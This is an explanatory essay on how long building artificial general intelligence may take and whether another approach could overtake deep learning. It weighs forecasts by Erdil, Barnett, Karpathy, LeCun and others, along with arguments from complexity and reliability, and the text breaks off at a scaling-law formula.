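# How long it will take to build artificial general intelligence, and whether another technology could beat deep learning to it

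## What is to be built, and how the effort is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Research on thinking machines goes back to the 1950s, but the term AGI is newer. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, trace its popularity to a 2007 book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, who adopted it at the suggestion of Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Some of the largest AI companies now say they aim to build AGI. Forecasts of how long it will take range from a year or two to most of a century, and some researchers think the technology those companies use can't produce AGI at all.

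Part of the dispute is about what AGI means. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, sets the lower bar of matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, would require a single system to pass five tests. One of them is working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, so his AGI would need a robot body. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig have argued that large language models (LLMs, the text-trained models behind ChatGPT and its rivals) already qualify as AGI because of their breadth.

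The wording of the question can shift forecasts by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. They asked another 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labour, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2116.

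The two events are forecast 69 years apart, though they should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They suspect framing, but they also point out that the second group had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering, and that some people may have taken "automation" to mean adoption even though they were told to consider only feasibility. Whatever the cause, a forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI.

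It also matters which event a forecast refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the first existence of a capable system, probably inside the company that made it, from its wide use and from measurable change in the economy. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The engineering effort is the work needed to reach the first of these events.

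### The technology stack

Engineers describe an AI system as a stack of layers, and someone who wants to replace "the present technology" may mean any of them.

Chips are the bottom layer. Training an AI model is mostly multiplying and adding numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs) do many of these calculations in parallel. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips for weeks or months. Alternatives to these chips include neuromorphic hardware, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do, and analog computing, which represents numbers with physical quantities such as voltages. The main attraction of both is lower energy use.

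Next comes the design of the model. Today's models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units, hence the name "deep" learning. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the layer above. In a network for images, the early layers detect edges and the later ones combine edges into faces or objects. These features emerge as training changes the weights, without anyone writing them by hand.

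Most leading models use an arrangement of units called the transformer. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the attention mechanism computes a relevance score for the other tokens it can draw on, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions. In the sentence "the trophy would not fit in the case because it was too big", attention lets the network connect "it" with "trophy". The drawback is that twice as much text requires about four times as many comparisons. In newer designs such as Mamba and S4, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. These designs count as alternatives at this layer, although they are still neural networks.

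Then there is the learning method, which for nearly all of these models is gradient descent. The computer measures the model's error on some examples, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Suppose a toy network has a single weight, currently 1, and multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the squared error is 0.64. Another step brings the weight to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3. Training a large model repeats this process with billions of weights or more.

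Developers apply the method in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 gives only 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error, and the model learns grammar and a great many facts in the process. Post-training then refines the model, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program raises the probability of those that earn a reward. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Genewein and colleagues note that over the past year these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use.

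Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. The model can still look things up and take notes, but unlike an employee, it does not learn permanently from its work. Continual learning would let it do so while in use. A more radical alternative is to replace gradient descent altogether, for instance with evolutionary search, which makes many variants of a solution, keeps the best and varies those again.

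Data is a separate layer. Developers pretrain models on material from across the internet, which workers and software first filter and clean. Developers also increasingly add synthetic data generated by other models or simulations. The alternatives are different kinds of experience, such as video or an agent's own trials in a simulated or physical world.

The top layer is the software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects models such as GPT-5 to a chat window, web access and other programs. Such software, often called scaffolding, can give a model a memory, a browser and a loop in which it plans, acts and checks the result. People call this combination an AI agent. Much recent progress has come from letting models compute for longer before they answer, writing out intermediate steps. One alternative for this layer is a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural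 networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. For example, a network might propose solutions and a logical checker might reject the bad ones.

### Evolution or paradigm shift

Some of these replacements would leave most of the stack unchanged, while others would replace most of it. Genewein and colleagues call the smaller changes evolutions of the present paradigm. These are areas of work that already have a large research community with access to the biggest models: longer or unlimited context, working memory, continual learning, and better decisions in interactive settings. They report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach falls short of human-level AGI without such additions, and they expect some of them to be necessary. They use "paradigm shifts" to mean completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. Their examples include neuromorphic and analog hardware, and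 models that use reinforcement learning from the start instead of text prediction. They consider these shifts nearly impossible to forecast.

The advantages of a new paradigm may become visible only at large scale, and reaching that scale takes money and a lot of engineering on chips and software that may not suit it. Results from a small prototype, whether good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the idea.

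The border between the two categories is not sharp. A world model, for example, is the part of a system that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to the system's own actions. Genewein and colleagues mention explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift, but they also treat integrating world models as an active direction within current research. It is therefore useful to ask which layers a proposed alternative actually replaces.

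The best-known proposal comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and is outlined in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), published when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun starts by observing that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions of examples and trials and still do worse. His design has six modules. One perceives the current state of the world, and another, the world model, predicts the results of different actions. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes, and an actor module searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. The other two modules handle short-term memory and overall control.

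The world model is the main part of LeCun's design. To train it, he would use two neural networks, called encoders, to turn two successive stretches of video into abstract summaries, and a third network would learn to predict the second summary from the first. Because the model predicts a summary, whereas an LLM has to predict the next token itself, it can leave out details that are both unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact position of every leaf on the trees beside a road.

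This is a serious departure in model design, training objective and, to some extent, data, but it is still deep learning. LeCun assumes that all six modules are differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in a module's input would alter its output. Gradient descent relies on this property, and the outline uses gradients for planning as well as training. The system could use the same chips. Sarma and colleagues put LeCun among the advocates of a paradigm shift, but they add that this camp shares the belief that reaching AGI will involve deep learning and require much more than scaling.

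The purely symbolic program in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) uses little of the stack above except an ordinary computer. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, a family of tests in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to infer the rule. It uses no neural network, pretrained model or training text. Its designers wrote a set of symbolic operations by hand, and evolutionary search combines them into candidate rules until one fits the examples.

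### Four measures of effort

People who disagree about the size of the job are often using different units, and a project can be small by one measure and very large by another. The units are person-years (the work of one person for one year), money, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and calendar time.

The length of the program is an especially poor guide to the effort involved. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a single 200-line Python file that trains and runs a small GPT-type language model without outside software libraries. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that the file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". But most of the work and money go into efficiency. An earlier Karpathy project, a complete ChatGPT-style system, has about 8,000 lines. According to Willison (2025), in *nanochat*,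 training it takes four hours on a rented machine with eight GPUs and costs about $100, and the resulting model can just about hold a conversation.

Those four hours come to 32 chip-hours. A run on 100,000 chips for 60 days, which is within the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for pretraining, comes to 144 million chip-hours, 4.5 million times as many. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The small program and the giant one have much the same core idea, so even if AGI needs only a few thousand lines of code, we can infer almost nothing from that about its cost.

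Extra people don't reliably save time either. Adding engineers doesn't shorten a two-month training run, and the next design may depend on its result. Coordination also gets harder, because ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. Genewein and colleagues argue that automated researchers could think far faster than humans but would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.

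The researchers in the 2023 survey gave similar answers when Grace and colleagues asked what would have slowed the previous decade of AI progress most. Overall, they rated halving the fall in the price of computing as the most damaging change and halving researcher effort as one of the least. But their answers varied widely, and so many people chose 0% or 100% that some had probably misread the question.

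Waiting can save a great deal of money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these increase effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, roughly tenfold a year. They estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A modest company might later be able to afford an effort that only a giant company can afford now, although the larger company would have moved on by then.

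Person-years are also becoming harder to count because AI systems do part of the work. Genewein and colleagues cite, for example, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. An estimate that assumes human programmers working at their old speed will be too high for such work, but may be about right for work that consists of waiting for experiments.

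### Four views of the task

People hold roughly four views about what remains to be done, some of which can overlap. The first is that AGI is decades away, because many abilities are still missing and each will need long research and engineering. The second is that present methods will produce AGI within years as developers add computation and data. This view relies on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computation. The third is that deep learning as now practised will stall, or that a better technology will overtake it. The fourth is that a small independent team could succeed, because the missing piece is a good idea and the giant companies may be looking in the wrong place.

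These views differ on how much remains to be discovered and how much remains to be built. People who expect scaling to suffice think the discoveries are mostly made and the remaining work is largely construction, however expensive. People who back a small team think an important discovery is still missing, but that little construction would be needed after it. Those who expect decades of work usually think a lot remains to be both discovered and built. Supporters of a different technology think a good deal remains to be discovered, and how much remains to be built depends on the technology, since a new method that runs on existing chips is a far smaller undertaking than one that needs its own.

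## The view that building AGI will take decades

Most people who expect AGI to take decades accept that AI is improving fast, but doubt that it has progressed as far towards AGI as it seems to have. Ege Erdil made the most detailed recent case for this view while he was a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI trends. Erdil believes in deep learning and expects AI to transform the economy eventually, so his argument doesn't depend on the technology failing.

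### Erdil's forecast

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave even odds that AI would fully automate remote work, meaning the jobs that people can do from home, within about 20 years of April 2025. He put the chance of this happening within ten years at around 30%.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon usually extrapolate a trend, and Erdil asks which trend to use. No test measures how much remote work AI could take over. The share of US income that goes to workers is a more direct measure, but extrapolating it would put automation a century or more away. He settles on revenue, particularly that of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. To estimate the level revenue would have to reach, he starts with the wages of Americans whose jobs can be done remotely, about $7.4 trillion a year. He multiplies this by four to cover the whole world, then lowers the result to roughly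 $20 trillion a year because poorer countries have fewer such jobs.

If Nvidia's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had been growing by roughly the same amount each quarter, adding about $20 billion to the annual rate, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. Nvidia's revenue had to double about seven more times to reach $20 trillion. If each doubling takes a year, that takes seven years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, it takes 26 years.

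He expects a slowdown because fast-growing industries usually have one. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s. Since 2000, it has doubled at most twice, after adjusting for inflation.

The figure of 20 years comes from a different calculation. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, or about 10^25 for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had a combined capacity of 4 × 10^21 operations a second, equivalent to four million brains. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends a very generous $10 trillion a year on it, the total will reach 10^26 in 20 years, about ten times the human figure. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. The brain estimate could easily be off by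 a factor of ten or more in either direction, which would move the date by years.

### Moravec's paradox

Erdil expects AI to need so much computation because computers' speed advantage over people shrinks as tasks become more like ordinary work. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that an AI agent could do in early 2025.

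The idea behind this is known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement but very little time to improve abstract thought. People therefore perceive and move without effort but struggle with abstract thought, which is easier for engineers to reproduce in machines.

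Erdil adds that how much people differ in an ability can indicate whether evolution has optimised it. He and Barnett discussed chess as an example in a March 2025 podcast debate, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* Chess computers needed a roughly 100,000-fold gain from faster hardware and better software to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Human brains vary far less than that in size and energy use, so evolution can't have tuned them for chess. By contrast, nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture. Erdil suspects that evolution has already done a lot of optimising for abilities in which people differ little, and that machines will be slow to catch up. In his view, these abilities include common sense, carrying out plans, and adapting plans when something goes wrong.

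His examples were good at the time. Anthropic's Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, even though its training text was full of walkthroughs. When something unexpected happened, models playing such games often concluded that the game was broken. In another test, models had to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, at a dollar per look, and were told that if any file was empty, all the lower-numbered ones were empty too. The password could only be in the last file, but the models opened files at random.

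This no longer describes the best systems in December 2026. Agents now carry out software projects that last for hours or days, and they have become much better at unfamiliar games. But some of the gap remains. In July 2026, Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed the evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He described an AI-managed café in Stockholm that had ordered 120 eggs with no way to cook them and had spent most of its money in two months.

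Moravec's paradox also has exceptions. Vision is far older than language, yet deep learning became good at recognising objects in photographs years before it could hold a conversation. By Erdil's test, conversation should have been one of the last abilities AI acquired, because nearly everyone can talk, but AI acquired it early. The internet is full of photographs and text, whereas nobody has recorded people's working days on anything like the same scale. A lack of training data therefore explains the pattern at least as well as evolution does, and companies can obtain more data.

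Erdil partly agrees. In the debate, he thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of data showing models making and following plans could easily be enough to supply the missing ability. He was unsure how anyone would produce such data, and at what cost.

### Barnett's case, and what has happened since

Matthew Barnett, Erdil's opponent in the debate and also from Epoch, accepted nearly all of these limitations but still expected progress to be two or three times faster. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year, Erdil said in about 35 years and Barnett said in 10 to 15. These estimates are loose: Erdil also said in the debate that a system able to do any remote job was perhaps 30 years away, but a month later he gave 20 years in an essay for nearly the same milestone.

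Barnett mainly argues that AI has been mastering whole fields of ability one after another: games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four are left, 10 to 15 years should be enough to master them. He added that whenever a puzzle was supposed to show that language models were stupid, they seemed to solve it soon afterwards. Since most jobs need several abilities together, AI might have a modest economic effect until it acquires the last of them, and then a very large one.

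Erdil replied that AI mastered those three fields while computation grew by nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion. He expected a little more than three further orders by 2030, which might be enough for one more field. He also doubted the count of missing abilities, because someone in 2010 could equally well have said that one or two were missing, and each success since then has made people notice abilities that nobody had thought to list.

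They traced much of their disagreement to transfer, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. If transfer is strong, a moderate amount of data on planning and office work would be enough, because the model already has so much general knowledge. If it's weak, developers would have to collect data for one activity after another. In July 2026, Wiblin still listed the strength of transfer among the main unknowns and said the companies had published very little about it.

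Both men then went to work on the missing data at Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces and sells them to AI developers for reinforcement learning. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the narrowness of current agents is "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". But it also argues that fully automating software engineering might come surprisingly late, after AI has taken over a large share of other office work, because the job includes planning, coordinating and deciding what to build.

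Erdil's forecast can be checked against later figures for revenue, the measure he trusted most. He had already cut his estimate for remote work from about 40 years to 30 between November 2023 and March 2025, mainly because AI companies were growing faster than he had expected. Their growth then sped up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. In 2023 Erdil had thought leading companies might reach $30 billion to $100 billion in ten years, but Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion by July 2026.

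Under Sharmake's repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what goes into AI and not what comes out. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also help with this objection, because that revenue comes from people who pay to use the models.

The slowdown may still come. According to You and Bye, coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness around the end of 2025, which would produce a burst of growth and then a pause. If revenue triples every year, it will grow from $105 billion to $20 trillion in less than five years. But if growth starts at that rate and slows by Erdil's 30% at each doubling, it will take about 20 years, almost exactly his original estimate. So AI companies' success since 2025 is strong evidence against his expectation that growth would slow, but hardly any evidence against his date if growth slows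 from here.

Erdil's prediction about cost has been less accurate. He expected agents to become more expensive relative to people as tasks got longer and messier. Wiblin reports an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that the AI's cost stayed at around 3% of what a person would have charged as software tasks got longer. But these tasks were tidy, and Erdil's prediction was mostly about messy ones.

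He was right that benchmarks are poor guides to how well AI can do whole jobs. By mid-2026, AI graders preferred the best model's work to a professional's more than 95% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations. Yet MIT FutureTech's summary *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (April 2026) reported that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That second figure is eight months old, too old in this field to be taken as a description of today's models.

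Erdil also said in the debate that he had never seen a language model propose an interesting new definition in mathematics, which he found odd given how much knowledge the models contained. Wiblin reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. Although the model produced a proof rather than a definition, Erdil himself pointed out that proving hard theorems often requires new concepts. He never thought mathematics mattered much to the economy, so he could concede this point without changing his forecast.

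FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares the published estimates of well-known forecasters. Everyone in the comparison who revised their estimate between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

### Arguments from complexity

Erdil reasons from economic data. Older arguments start from how hard it is to build, or even understand, anything very complicated.

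Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, drew two lessons from software projects that people now apply to AGI. One, from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Someone has to divide the work up again, experienced staff have to stop working to teach the newcomers the system, and coordination takes more effort as the team grows.

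In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two parts. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as a clumsy programming language or a slow computer. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself, because programmers have to work out exactly what the program must do in every case and how its parts affect one another. Better tools remove only the accidental part. If that part is half the work, perfect tools can at most double productivity, and a tenfold gain would require it to be nine-tenths of the work. Brooks predicted that no single invention would bring a tenfold gain within a decade. If human intelligence consists of thousands of interacting abilities, and if engineers have to specify each one, building AGI would be an extreme case of essential complexity, which better tools could not remove.

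Deep learning avoids the second "if". Gradient descent finds a way for a language model to resolve a pronoun, for example, without anyone specifying how. The program that runs the training can be very short, as Karpathy's 200-line file shows. The essential complexity ends up in the weights, where no engineer has to write it or understand it.

But someone still has to decide what counts as a good result and build a test for it, which Erdil and colleagues describe as the hard part of their business. It's easy to check whether a program passes its existing tests, but much harder to grade an agent on whether its code will be easy to maintain, or on whether it understood a customer who didn't quite know what they wanted. Brooks's essential complexity is still there, but in the training environment instead of the program. This also fits what agents have become good at. Redwood Research's *AIs can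 now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can often complete huge software engineering jobs when the result is easy to check and the work requires little new thinking. Most of the essential complexity in such a job is settled in advance. When an agent translates a program into another language, for example, the old program serves as the specification.

Brooks's point about staffing applies fairly well to human researchers. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research team grew from tens of people to thousands without a radical increase in the pace of its progress. The point applies less well to AI workers, because copies of a model all start with the same training. Nobody has to teach each one the basics, although they still have to coordinate.

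In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows science. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so further understanding gets harder to reach. Allen and Greaves argued that even if computers improve exponentially, the understanding needed to program them with human-level intelligence does not. They thought that people at the end of this century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near, meaning the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and progress accelerates out of control.

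The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts Allen and Greaves were attacking, replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain. The rest of the brain's complexity arises as it grows and learns. But a short design can still be very hard to find. Developments since 2011 have weakened Allen and Greaves's argument more than Kurzweil's reply did. They assumed that builders would first need a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers have built systems that write, program and prove theorems without that understanding, and they only partly understand the systems themselves.

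Harder problems may still be slowing AI research as a field. A researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year during a machine-learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that the extra productivity had only kept progress roughly steady. We'd expect that if the remaining problems were getting harder. This is one anecdote, and how far AI can now offset the effect by doing research itself is a separate dispute.

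In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, explains why experts have so often been too optimistic. For example, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Mitchell blames four mistaken assumptions. People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, though it may not be one. They expect what is easy for humans to be easy for machines, contrary to Moravec's paradox. They give programs and tests names such as "reading comprehension" and then take the names literally. They also assume that intelligence is all in the brain and does not need a body.

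The tree-climbing comparison is weaker now than it was in 2021, because it fits chess programs, which can only play chess, much better than a single model that can write a contract, find a bug and plan a trip. The warning about names still holds, as the contrast between GDPval and freelance work shows. Whether intelligence needs a body depends partly on what one means by AGI, since a definition limited to computer work leaves bodies out. Mitchell doesn't give a date, and if we don't know what intelligence consists of, we can't say with confidence whether AGI is two years away or fifty.

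### Reliability

People who make the reliability argument accept that AI can already do most things some of the time. They think it will take a long time to get from AI that usually works to AI that can be trusted.

In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that he thought useful AI agents would need about a decade of the kind of work he had led on self-driving cars at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, and his team had got through two or three of them in about five years. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986, and Waymo, Google's self-driving project, gave Karpathy a perfect ride around 2014, but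 in 2025 he still didn't consider self-driving solved.

The arithmetic is simple. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then

chance of finishing without an error = *p*^*n*

If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time. At that rate, a 1,000-step task succeeds 37% of the time. To keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long, the error rate per step has to fall by about a factor of ten.

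Yann LeCun makes much the same argument about the text that language models produce. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his formula. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

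The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. A model that reasons in writing can notice and correct a wrong intermediate answer, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. This is the main reply in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong discussion. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on Stanford's computer science site, similarly concludes that the algebra holds but leaves open whether it describes a real system in which a checker guides the model.

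Correcting mistakes can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten of them. The rate of lasting errors is then 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But the agent needs a way to detect its mistakes. Tests can reveal a programmer's mistake within seconds, while a café manager may need weeks to discover that the new menu was a bad idea.

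Evidence on real tasks shows that failures cluster on particular tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks of that length, the model always succeeds on about a third, sometimes succeeds on a third and never succeeds on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help only on the middle third, whereas they would help on all the tasks if errors struck at random. This clustering causes the simple formula to underestimate success on some tasks and overestimate it on others.

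The formula still gives a rough sense of how hard high reliability is to reach. By mid-2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, a series of notes on these measurements, Kwa points out that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%. If errors came at a constant rate, a model that succeeded half the time on 24-hour tasks would reach 98% only on tasks of about 40 minutes. But task length has been doubling about every four months since mid-2024, and at that pace models would reach 98% on 24-hour tasks in under two years. Under the formula, adding nines at a steady rate is equivalent to exponential growth in task length. The argument therefore implies decades only if each nine takes much longer than the roughly two years it took at Tesla, or if AGI needs a great many of them. On software tasks,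 a nine has recently taken a little over a year.

Karpathy soon changed his mind about part of this. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work". In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically have worked since (quoted in Willison, 2026). Wiblin attributes the change to more data and computation, which lowered the error rate per step enough that delegating tasks saved time. Karpathy's February statement covers programming, where work is easy to check, and it doesn't withdraw his estimate of a decade for AGI.

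Self-driving has also advanced since Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo had very few cars. In November 2026 Fortune reported, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo had also just paused driverless freeway rides across the country, after several cars drove into a construction closure. Both facts fit Karpathy's view that a product can be useful and still need more nines of reliability. Patel had suggested that other kinds of work might be automated faster than driving, because today's models already have the general perception and common sense that Tesla had to build from scratch. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that the models already had, but he agreed that software spreads far more easily than cars.

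### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

All of these arguments allow that AGI will come eventually. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues went further, offering a mathematical proof that no one can produce human-like AI by learning from data within any practical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including any yet to be invented. Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might appropriately do in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks an appropriate behaviour at least slightly more often than random guessing would. According to their theorem, no method can reliably do this in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some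 fixed power of the size of the situations. Methods that need more than polynomial time can require an astronomical amount of computation even for situations of modest size.

The proof connects this task to a problem that computer scientists had already shown to be hard. In that problem, someone receives samples from an unknown source and must decide whether a short program can predict the source perfectly or no short program can do noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If the engineer had a fast learning method, they could solve this problem quickly by running the method on the samples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program beats chance, the source must be predictable, and if it doesn't, the source must be the other kind. Because the problem is NP-hard, this would give fast (possibly randomised) methods for a huge family of problems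 that most computer scientists believe have none. The theorem depends on that belief, which is still unproved.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2024) raised the most important objection within months. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible source of data, including sources that an adversary has constructed to be as confusing as possible, but human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure. To extend the proof to human behaviour, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that it is among the hard cases. They'd also have to account for a real learning system's built-in leanings towards some patterns over others, which may happen to suit the data.

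NP-hard problems often have easy instances. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard too, yet programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of them. The success of language models suggests that learning human behaviour may also be easier than the theorem implies, since they learned from data to pick an appropriate reply far more often than chance across an enormous range of situations. Van Rooij and colleagues regard such systems as poor imitations of human thought. But the theorem requires performance only just above chance, so even poor imitations can count against applying it to human behaviour.

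Even a repaired proof would be an odd basis for a forecast of decades. It would rule out building AGI by learning from data as firmly in 2100 as in 2030, and it would leave open whether people could build AGI in some other way.

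## The view that scaling present methods will get there soon

People who expect AGI within a few years mostly argue from the record of the past decade. As developers trained neural networks with more computation and data, the networks got better at a widening range of tasks. If a little more scaling is enough to reach AGI, the remaining work is mostly funding and building bigger systems.

The strongest form of this view is that scale alone will be enough. A DeepMind team led by Scott Reed came close to it in 2022, when it wrote that a generally capable agent "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters". Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) quote that sentence in *Position* to argue against it. Few researchers now defend the claim that scale alone is enough. Genewein and colleagues write that enlarging the pretraining of transformers won't produce AGI, but they think today's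 methods may grow into AGI as developers add parts to them without replacing the core.

The broader view, that scaling plus ordinary improvements will be enough, has much more support. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that LLMs and everything like them would fail. The heads of AI companies have been more confident. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected very powerful systems within two or three years. Both men were raising money at the time, so their confidence is weaker evidence than the measurements behind it.

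### A formula for a model's error

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan showed that a language model's error falls smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computation they spend. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed budget should divide it between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (mostly the weights that training adjusts), and fitted a formula to the results:

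L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

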